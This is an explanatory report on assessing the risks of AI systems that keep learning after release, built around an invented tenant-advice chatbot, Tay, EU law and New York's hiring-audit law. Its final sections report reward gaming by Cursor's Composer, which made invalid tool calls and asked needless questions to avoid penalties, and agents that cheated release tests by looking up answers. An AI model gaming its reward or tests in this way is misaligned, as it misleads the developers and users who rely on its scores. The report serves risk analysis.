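# Assessing the risks of AI systems that learn after release: harm to users, to people in the training data and to the public

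## Which systems, people and risks are in question?

An AI system that learns after release is software whose behaviour keeps changing because it takes in data or feedback from its use. Chatbots, recommendation feeds and coding assistants can all work this way. Assessing the risks of such a system means working out how it might hurt someone, how likely that is and what could prevent it, even though the system's behaviour may change after the assessment. The people at risk include those whose data trains the system, those who use it, and other members of the public affected by it.

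### Learning systems and modifiable systems

Most AI systems are built around a model, a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. In conventional products, training stops before release.

A learning system is software whose behaviour changes after release because of the data or feedback it receives in use. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) discusses Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release on Twitter. The paper uses a narrower definition of "learning software": software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Behaviour is the better criterion because a chatbot can treat a returning user differently without any change to its program or weights.

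European law takes a similar approach. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) defines adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input may later give a different result. Because the Act says "may", software that never adapts can still count as AI. The definition also suggests testing a system by asking it the same questions in March and in June and comparing the answers. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one changed answer proves little, but a shift across several hundred answers would be hard to attribute to chance. The guidelines are not binding, and they refer to systems that learn automatically, so it is unclear whether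 a company that retrains its model by hand twice a year has an adaptive system in the legal sense. Its users will meet changed behaviour either way, and the broader definition of a learning system includes such a model.

A modifiable system is one that people other than its developer can change, for example by training it further or by giving it tools such as web search or calendar access. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) drew an early form of this distinction in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They imagined an artificial agent controlled by a table and asked what responsibility the designer has if the table is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

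Current products spread out along a similar scale. At one end stands the frozen model, which the developer trains, tests, releases and then leaves alone. Next comes periodic retraining, where the developer gathers data from use and brings out a new version every few weeks or months. The raw material is plentiful: King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. (A policy shows what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does, and King and colleagues found that the policies often omit essential information.)

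A system with memory of past conversations can keep notes about a user and feed them back in with the next question, so it adapts to that person while the underlying model stays the same. In June 2026, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, which now carries context forward from earlier chats and revises what it has stored over time (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). The most frequent updates come from near-continuous training. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the makers of the programming tool Cursor train their coding model on live use and can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours.

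Modification by outsiders does not fit on this line, which shows how often a model changes rather than who changes it. If a developer publishes a model's weights and never updates them, the developer's version is frozen, but many altered copies may be in use.

### A chatbot for tenants

An invented example illustrates the roles. A small software firm builds a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and eviction, and a housing charity puts it on its website. Tenants can rate each answer from one to five stars. Every night the firm retrains the model on the day's conversations, using the stars as the reward signal, which is the number that training is meant to increase, and a new checkpoint is live by morning. The charity can also change the chatbot by uploading its leaflets or connecting a tool that fills in court forms. The chatbot is therefore both a learning system and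 a modifiable one.

The firm is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The charity is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in a particular service or workplace. The corresponding legal terms on the European Commission's *Article 3* page are "provider" and "deployer", which do not exactly match everyday usage. A body that commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so the charity would be one if it had ordered the chatbot and given it the charity's name, even if none of its staff had written any code. The firm has probably built on a general-purpose model from a much larger company. In that case both companies are developers, but only one of them sees the tenants' conversations.

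The same list defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. On that wording, retraining that the provider planned from the start would not count, however much the system's answers had changed after a year of nightly retraining.

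### Following one tenant's data

Suppose a tenant, Maria, asks the chatbot about an eviction notice. She types in her address, her landlord's name and the rent she owes, and explains that she fell behind because her brother, who lives with her, lost his job through illness. The chatbot replies that her broken heating may give her a defence and drafts a letter. She rates the response five stars. At this point Maria is a user, and she may lose her home if the letter states the wrong deadline for replying to the court.

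That night her conversation goes into the training data. Maria is now also a training-data subject, meaning a person whom the training data describes or whose words, images or behaviour it contains. So are her brother and the landlord, though neither has used the chatbot or agreed to anything. Her brother's illness and the landlord's alleged neglect are now part of the material that shapes the chatbot's answers, and in a bad case, details of either could appear in a stranger's conversation.

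By the next morning's checkpoint, five-star ratings from Maria and other tenants who were pleased to hear that they had a defence have moved the model slightly towards answers like the one she received. Over some weeks the chatbot drifts into encouraging tenants to withhold rent whenever a repair is late, though the law allows this in only some of their cases. Landlords go without rent they are owed and file for eviction. The housing court receives several hundred defences in nearly identical words, its clerks fall behind, and tenants who have never heard of the chatbot wait longer for hearings about damp and mould. The landlords, the court's staff and these other tenants are third parties, meaning people whom the system affects although they neither use it nor are harmed through the training data.

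Maria can also become a third party. Suppose she settles with her landlord, stops using the chatbot, and a year later sues over the damp with a lawyer's help. Her hearing comes four months late because of the backlog. Neither what she typed nor the answers she received caused the delay, so she is a third party to this harm, though she is also a former user and a training-data subject. The three categories describe how a harm reaches someone, and one person can be harmed in all three ways. Maria's consent to the chatbot's terms therefore cannot cover her brother, and it has no bearing on the court's waiting list.

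The groups also include less obvious people. The charity's caseworkers are users if they look up answers in the chatbot, and so is a landlord who poses as a tenant to see what advice tenants are getting. A neighbour whom Maria names as a witness becomes a training-data subject.

Software firms have long assessed mostly the risks to themselves. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed two established lists of software risks. Only one of the twelve risks in the first list concerned the effect of the finished software on users, society or the environment, and only two of the sixty-four in the second concerned users. A firm that worked from lists like these would consider late delivery, or losing its contract with the charity, well before it considered the court. Tan and colleagues also consider whether a person can opt out. Maria can close the browser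 window, but her landlord has no such choice, and a court cannot refuse to receive a defence because software drafted it.

### Risk, hazard and harm

The word "risk" needs a firmer meaning than it has in conversation, and a much-used one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who wrote at a time of public argument over nuclear power. To analyse a risk, they held, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

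R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) advised beginning with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. In that scenario, a tenant using the chatbot might get an answer that is correct for her city, act on it in time, and leave behind nothing that another user could read. The other scenarios are departures from this one. Three follow, with invented figures for a single month.

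| Scenario | Probability | Households harmed | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer reveals one tenant's private details | 5% | 1 | 7.5% |
| A new checkpoint gives the wrong deadline for one type of notice | 2% | 40 | 2.5% |
| The chatbot wrongly encourages tenants to withhold rent | 0.5% | 300 | 0.5% |

The last column adds the probabilities upwards from the bottom row, which works only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive. Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of this column against the damage a risk curve. They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products are the same. Here the products add up to 2.35 households a month, which matches none of the outcomes in the table and would not help anyone decide what to fix. The AI Act defines risk as a combination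 of the probability of harm and its severity. This avoids the multiplication but leaves out the scenario, which a developer needs in order to know where to intervene.

Counting households is a simplification because damage can have several components, as Kaplan and Garrick allowed. A leaked illness, for example, can't be measured in weeks of delay at a court. For learning systems, a sensible adaptation is to record the damage separately for people in the training data, users and third parties. Otherwise the one household in the top row, which has permanently lost its privacy, is easily overlooked next to the three hundred in the bottom row.

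No risk analysis can list every possible accident, and critics of a well-known study of reactor safety concluded that no such analysis deserves trust. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is endless but rejected the conclusion, because every alternative course of action has unforeseen scenarios too. That includes the charity's telephone advice line. They proposed adding a category called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it, including the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. For a learning system, that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the system keeps changing. Six months without incident for the tenant chatbot cover about 180 past checkpoints, but tonight's checkpoint will be new. The record still has some value because each checkpoint closely resembles the one before, but it loses value as the changes accumulate.

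Risk also differs from hazard. Kaplan and Garrick used the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Safeguards can reduce a risk as far as one likes, but never to zero. For software, a hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and harm is a loss to a person, a group or an institution. For example, a checkpoint that gives the wrong deadline is a hazard when it runs on a website where tenants with open cases look for help. Harm occurs when a tenant misses the date and the court rules against her. There may be a safeguard between the two, such as a caseworker who reads every letter before it goes out. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards, is useful because it can begin before anyone is harmed.

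### What "sociotechnical" adds

The definition of a hazard should include a system's surroundings, because inspecting the technology alone can miss the cause of a problem. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the word "sociotechnical" to researchers at the Tavistock Institute in Britain, whom the owner of a large coal mine called in after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were wiping out the gain. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines needed many men at once and merged their output into a single figure, so the teams lost their pride and their rivalry.

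A technical analysis covers whether the code works and whether the system meets its specification. A sociotechnical assessment also covers the people, organisations and incentives around the software. Chen and Metcalf complain that companies and governments now use the term "sociotechnical" loosely, sometimes as a label for whatever seems too hard for engineers. For the tenant chatbot, however, the assessment would cover specific questions, such as whether frightened tenants give more stars to comforting answers than to correct ones, and whether the charity's funder pays by the number of conversations. It would also cover who at the court would notice that hundreds of defences share the same wording, and whether that person would know whom to ring.

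Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed standards and research on risk evaluation, including work specific to AI, and found no mathematical expression of risk that explicitly represents how people, technology and organisations interact. They propose adding a multiplier between 0 and 2 to Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets. It falls below 1 when the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together well and rises above 1 when they do not. Their evidence that existing expressions omit this interaction is more convincing than their solution, because they do not specify how to calculate the multiplier, and their worked case, an AI system that warns of hydrogen leaks during the refuelling of ships, is qualitative. A single number would also not show which part of the arrangement had failed.

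The triplets can include this information without a new variable, as long as the scenarios include people. Suppose the charity is pleased with its chatbot, so it moves its caseworkers to other duties and stops checking letters. The model and its error rate have not changed, but a wrong deadline now reaches the tenant unchecked, so the probability in the second row of the table goes up.

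## Why do developers of learning systems owe extra care, and to whom?

Three computer ethicists have argued that whoever releases a learning system owes the public more care than the maker of ordinary software does. Their main example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in March 2016. When one organisation builds a chatbot and another runs it, each can blame the other for harm, as when a tenant misses a court deadline because nobody checked a letter written by a charity's chatbot. Microsoft had no such partner to blame because it both built and ran Tay.

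### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled the chatbot Tay on a Wednesday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft wanted Tay to chat with people on Twitter and pick up their habits of speech. It promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). In less than 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. By Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for it (Vanian, 2016).

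Lee, whom Miller and colleagues quote, said the team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested it under a range of conditions. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, but took full responsibility for not foreseeing that possibility. Miller and colleagues could not tell from the statement whether the developers knew of the vulnerability at launch, or whether they switched Tay off because of its messages or because of the outcry.

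### The argument for an extra burden of care

Miller and colleagues argue that somebody on the team behind a conventional program understands its fixed code well enough to trace an error to its source. They think it unlikely that anyone understands a running learning system in the same way, however competent the team, and conclude that the developer cannot be confident about how the system will behave.

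Releasing it anyway amounts to an experiment on the public. Microsoft called Tay an experiment. At a university, an institutional review board, which protects the people on whom researchers experiment, would probably have objected to the same proposal. Microsoft needed no such approval, and the people who came across Tay's messages had not volunteered to take part.

Miller and colleagues adapt a legal maxim: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". A developer may not foresee a particular failure, but anyone who releases learning software should expect some unforeseen behavior and prepare for it before release. By this standard, Microsoft deserves little credit for switching Tay off within a day, because the company was only reacting.

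A firm that releases a new checkpoint of a learning system every morning could test each one before anyone uses it, but what it learns about tonight's checkpoint starts to go out of date tomorrow. This, rather than opacity alone, sets learning systems apart, since large neural networks are hard to understand even when they are frozen. It is a weaker premise than "the developer cannot know", but it still supports the conclusion that developers owe extra care, because they have to keep updating what they know for as long as the system is in use.

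Miller and colleagues draw four duties from the argument. Developers must control the environment in which the system first learns, for instance by working with volunteers and regulating what they can feed it. The public needs better legal protection, and something like an institutional review board should examine every learning system that interacts with people at large. Developers must be exceptionally open about what they do not know, because a board cannot judge those gaps if it hears only what the firm understands. They must also test and filter more than they would for ordinary software, and wait longer before the system affects anyone outside the project.

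The call for review boards is based on the risk to people who never chose to take part. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla's autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The car's driver, who died, had opted in to the autopilot. Although the autopilot was not learning software, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the lorry driver, like Maria's landlord, was exposed to a product that somebody else had agreed to use.

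### Attackers, hindsight and shared blame

Lee blamed the attackers for the harm, but software that learns from the public is always open to such attacks, so its developer should expect them. Tay could not judge whether the people talking to it were credible. Miller and colleagues add that Microsoft could have had staff monitor Tay closely for at least the first day. The public would then have seen nothing offensive, and the attackers, unable to tell whether they had succeeded, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

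Car makers already work under a similar rule. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that disagrees with Miller and colleagues on much else notes that manufacturers must allow for failures caused by "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even where the law or the contract forbids such abuse. The attackers' guilt does not reduce the developer's negligence. The proposed remedy is harder to generalise, though, because a few employees can read one chatbot's public posts for a day, but not every private conversation that a popular assistant has in an hour.

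A second defence is that nobody could have foreseen Tay's failure. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and Lee noted that it had never faced such abuse. Motherboard objected that Twitter was well known as a hub for abusive language. That objection is stronger, because a system's hazards depend partly on where it is used, and XiaoIce earned its good record in a different setting. Miller and colleagues also cite their own warnings from 2008 and 2011, but these were so general that almost any failure would have confirmed them. The defence is weaker now than it was in 2016, because Tay itself is a precedent, and so is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot whose developer withdrew it in 2021 after it, too, made hateful remarks.

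Miller and colleagues also accept that many parties share the blame. In their 2008 paper they assigned responsibility to designers, buyers, those who train neural networks and anyone who deploys an artificial agent. In the paper on Tay they borrow an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that many small and mostly neutral actions can add up to something good or evil, and that societies should build structures that gather the good actions and isolate the bad. Sharing responsibility does not reduce the developer's part, since only the developer chooses what the system learns from. In practice, though, if the firm and the charity are equally responsible for a lapse, neither has a reason to be the one who reads the letters.

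The strongest objection is that so heavy a duty would keep useful products off the market. There is some evidence that legal duties have this effect. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* that when New York City began to require audits of automated hiring tools, some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that was a loss depends on how the tools compared with the people who would otherwise have read the applications, which the employers' decision to stop does not show.

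Miller and colleagues reply that they object to irresponsible experiments, not to the technology. Yet they also want developers to limit a system's contact with the public until they have tested it thoroughly in a controlled environment. This fits badly with their opening claim. If a learning system's later behaviour is unknowable, testing cannot reveal it beforehand, and the developer would wait for ever. Miller and colleagues need to explain how developers can proceed responsibly without knowing how the system will behave.

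### Conditions for a responsible experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental when it came out, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

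Developers of learning systems face what the technology scholar David Collingridge described as a dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change once the effects are clear, because society has come to depend on it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. A learning system makes the dilemma worse, because each round of retraining can bring back some of the early uncertainty after people have begun to rely on the product.

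Medicine protects the subjects of experiments mainly through informed consent, but van de Poel thinks developers of technology cannot rely on it to the same extent. A developer often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if it could, requiring consent from each of them would let any one person block the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. The information a rational person would need to decide whether to consent may also not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore went back to three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American "Common Rule"), traced their articles to four principles of medical ethics, and rewrote the requirements as sixteen conditions for technology. The table condenses these conditions and applies them to the tenant chatbot.

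| Principle | Conditions | For the tenant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks; monitor data and risks while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience | Try it on invented cases, then in one town, and keep the telephone advice line running |
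| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; distribute responsibilities clearly | Write into the contract who reads the letters and who can halt retraining |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Tell tenants that the chatbot learns from them, and let them refuse |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Give anyone facing eviction a human check, and pay those who lose by a wrong deadline |

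Microsoft met only some of the conditions on this list. It was evidently willing to stop, and it told people that Tay learned from them. But it opened Tay to Twitter's users on the first day instead of scaling up gradually, no representative body approved the experiment, and the people Tay insulted had no way to withdraw.

The conditions also help identify whom the developer owes. As a user, Maria can receive information and refuse to go on, so the conditions about autonomy protect her reasonably well. Her brother, whose illness is in the training data, needs the firm to ask whether it should keep such details at all. The tenants waiting behind the court's backlog can neither refuse nor withdraw. Since consent can't protect them as it does Maria, they have to rely on approval by a body that represents them, a fair distribution of hazards, and compensation. The developer therefore owes care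 to more people than its customers, and those with the least say in the matter need it most.

Van de Poel intends each condition on his list to hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides it, and he wants public debate to settle hard cases. This flexibility is sensible for a framework meant to cover both nanoparticles and driverless cars, but it means that much depends on who weighs the reasons. A firm in a hurry could decide for itself that the expected benefits outweigh three or four of the conditions.

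### Who should do the assessing?

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives developers a smaller role. It takes a sociotechnical view and infers that each company can make its own component safer without making anybody better off. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, but the levee's failure was only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths. Others included weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure. An assessor should therefore start with a harm and work back to the hazards that contribute to it, rather than start with a model's abilities and imagine what might follow.

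Deployers should therefore assess the risks of their particular uses and leave the full range of risks, including systemic ones, to others. Regulators should rely less on developers or deployers to assess risks alone, and should require or encourage them to bring in outsiders. The essay uses a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who ask whether an organisation has independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. Companies have plenty of capacity and technical expertise, but they lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger also worries that routines which make a firm efficient can filter out the information about risk and change that a regulator wants it to find.

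The essay's main example is the making and sharing of sexual images without the subject's consent. People who compile training datasets are better placed than model developers to keep such images out, and charities that work with victims are better placed than either to say which images qualify. Model developers still have to test what their models produce. The disagreement with Miller and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first looks, because both sides hold developers responsible and the essay denies only that developers have the knowledge or standing to do the whole job.

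Leaving assessment to deployers is only partly right for a tenant chatbot. The charity knows what frightened tenants ask, a housing lawyer knows the deadlines, and neither the firm nor the charity can speak for the court. But assessing a use depends on the system staying the same for a while. If the charity approves the chatbot in March and the firm retrains it every night, by June the charity is vouching for a model it has never examined. Only the firm knows what went into each checkpoint. Deployers can therefore assess a learning system only if the developer tells them what has changed, and no outsider can take over that duty.

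In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) questions the choice by American and European lawmakers to treat the harms of AI as risks to manage, arguing that it brings "policy baggage". Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt the technology and tries to fix it, so the option of not using it is overlooked. It works best for harms that can be counted. It can make a political decision look like a technical one, and it seldom compensates the injured. Legal liability at least lets the injured sue and makes whoever made the mistake pay for it.

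Each of these criticisms applies to the table of invented figures in the previous section. Whether a 2% chance of misleading forty households about a deadline is acceptable is a political question about tenants' homes, which can't be settled by calculation. The table also makes no provision for compensating those households, whereas van de Poel's list includes compensation. Still, liability would not cover everyone, because a claimant must be able to show what caused the loss. A tenant whose hearing comes four months late would have to trace the delay through several hundred strangers' court papers to one firm's reward signal. Assessment in advance, despite its problems, has the most to offer for harm of this kind.

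### New York's test of self-assessment

New York City has tried part of this with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results on its website and notify applicants. The law places these duties on employers, although most of them lease the tools from vendors who train and maintain the models. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

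The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only that the employer publish it.

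Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined how many employers had posted audit reports and notices. They drew a random sample of 391 from a list made up mostly of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job pages as an applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

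Outsiders cannot tell whether the 95% of employers with no report to be found broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer judges for itself whether it does, so two companies could use the same model and only one of them need an audit. An employer with no visible report may have no such tool, think the law does not apply, be withholding an unfavourable audit, or have published the report where a careful search would miss it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this inability to identify which employers are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

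The published impact ratios look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 fell below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have an incentive to withhold bad results, because a bad ratio on a public website could help a plaintiff win much more than the fines, which can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove selective publication. Their sample also leans towards graduate jobs, and the law was only a few months old at the time.

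The New York State Comptroller has since examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also called the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, which is serious because enforcement relies on complaints. The department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

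WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner. More staff may fix the problems with telephone calls, but they cannot by themselves end null compliance, which comes from letting each employer decide whether the law applies. The city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported that state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

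The New York evidence shows that an outside audit adds little when the audited party chooses whether to have one, pays for it and decides whether anyone sees it. This evidence concerns employers and what they publish, and it does not show that a developer's private testing is careless or dishonest. It is also not enough for the auditor to be formally independent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standard, to settle how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor hired by the employer often cannot see the vendor's training data. Yearly audits are a further weakness for learning systems, because if a tool is retrained every night, an audit of the January checkpoint describes only one of the 365 versions it goes through before the next audit.

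### Who answers for a modified model?

Local Law 144 leaves responsibility with the employer, no matter who trained the model. By contrast, under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, another party takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, or if it turns a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate and share information unless it had clearly ruled out a change to high-risk use. If the city had the charity use the chatbot to decide which tenants qualify for emergency housing benefit, the Act would probably class that use as high-risk, and the charity would become the provider even without retraining the chatbot.

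General-purpose models like the one the chatbot is built on come under separate rules, and the European Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. As a rough criterion, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

That threshold is very high. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the charity would have to train on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Its entire archive of case notes might come to 10 million, which is 500,000 times too few. The criterion is easy to check and spares small organisations paperwork designed for the largest AI companies. But it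 measures only the computing power used, and a small change can matter a great deal to the people who rely on the result. If the case notes date from before a change in the law, the charity could teach the chatbot an obsolete deadline in an afternoon and still not count as the model's provider.

In Miller and colleagues' view, the charity would still share the responsibility, because it trained and deployed the system. It also knows which notes it used and could test the chatbot's answers against current law. The original developer may never see the altered copy, but when it hands the model over, it can warn that further training can invalidate its test results and say which tests the charity should repeat.

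## How does a system change after people start using it?

When a charity trains a chatbot on its old case notes, somebody has decided to change the model. A learning system changes without a fresh decision each time, and its weights may be only one of the parts that change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a general rule for such changes. They wrote it for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by running commands or filling in forms, but it describes a chatbot equally well:

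θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ stands for the parts of the system that can change, τ for the record of what happened during a task, and r for the feedback. The procedure f combines them into the new parts, θ′, which the system uses for the next task. Over a series of tasks, the rule is θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). Because the changed system produces the next record, an error in one update can distort the data for the next.

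Shao and colleagues divide θ into the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the order of steps it goes through. Maria's five-star conversation with the tenant chatbot could change all of them:

- **Weights:** nightly training makes answers like the one she received slightly more likely for everybody.
- **Memory:** the chatbot saves a note that a letter about broken heating went down well, and retrieves it when another tenant mentions a boiler.
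- **Tools:** while helping her, the chatbot writes a small program that calculates court deadlines, and keeps it. If the program ignores public holidays, later tenants get wrong dates too.
- **Workflow:** the system starts drafting three letters instead of one and sending whichever it rates highest.

Developers often let a deployed agent adapt its memories or skills while its weights stay fixed, according to *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026).

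The designer chooses f to maximize the total of a measure of success, u(τᵢ, rᵢ), over many tasks. In practice, u usually measures task performance. Safety affects the updates only if somebody builds it into u or checks for it separately.

### Cursor's training loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, can change as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe the steps from programmers' reactions to a new checkpoint, which is an unusually detailed public example of the rule applied to weights.

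1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One cycle takes in billions of tokens.
2. A data pipeline converts those responses into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights in the light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
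5. If the results are good, the company releases the checkpoint, and collection begins again.

Live data is attractive because a developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. Fast updates also have a technical purpose. Feedback on last week's model is less useful for improving today's, and training on it makes the model more likely to take some behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore tries to train each checkpoint on reactions to that same checkpoint, or nearly so. Each cycle needs a lot of data because these reactions are a noisy signal.

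Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. With live training, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are plausible for a product with heavy traffic, but none of the three figures measures whether the model's code became less secure. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), argues more generally that showing a system is capable does not show that it is safe.

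Cursor also uses interactions to train later models. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained a newer model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents. A user's session can therefore influence a checkpoint the same day and a different model months later.

### Two ways of avoiding a bad score

Reward gaming, often called reward hacking, happens when a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Composer did this at least twice in live training.

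In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command). Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fails at 80 out of 100 very hard tasks when it makes a proper attempt. Most proper attempts then get a bad score, so training makes them less likely. An invalid call gets no score, so nothing makes it less likely, and over many updates such calls take up a growing share of the responses. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it.

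The other case was harder to spot because it involved clarifying questions, which a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a question contains no code to penalise, so Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Because of a quirk, the reward function never began to discourage questions, however many Composer was already asking. Cursor's monitoring showed the share of responses with edits falling steeply, and the engineers changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

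A system can also cheat on its release tests. In a talk covered in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described agents that searched a project's version history for the finished solution to a test task, or looked for copies of the answers online. Cursor now removes the history during such tests and restricts which websites the agent can reach. A tenant chatbot could pass its deadline test in the same way if it could look up the answers.

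### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that the model will find it harder to exploit these flaws unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish are "less forgiving", so each attempt at gaming the reward in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but gaming arises where the reward fails to capture what users want, so their condition excludes the cases where gaming occurs.

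Their own examples only partly support the claim. They credit monitoring, not complaints, with exposing the needless questions. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered the missing function's outline from a leftover cache file, and the company's monitoring tools found the shortcut. In both settings, someone had to watch something other than the reward to find the problem.

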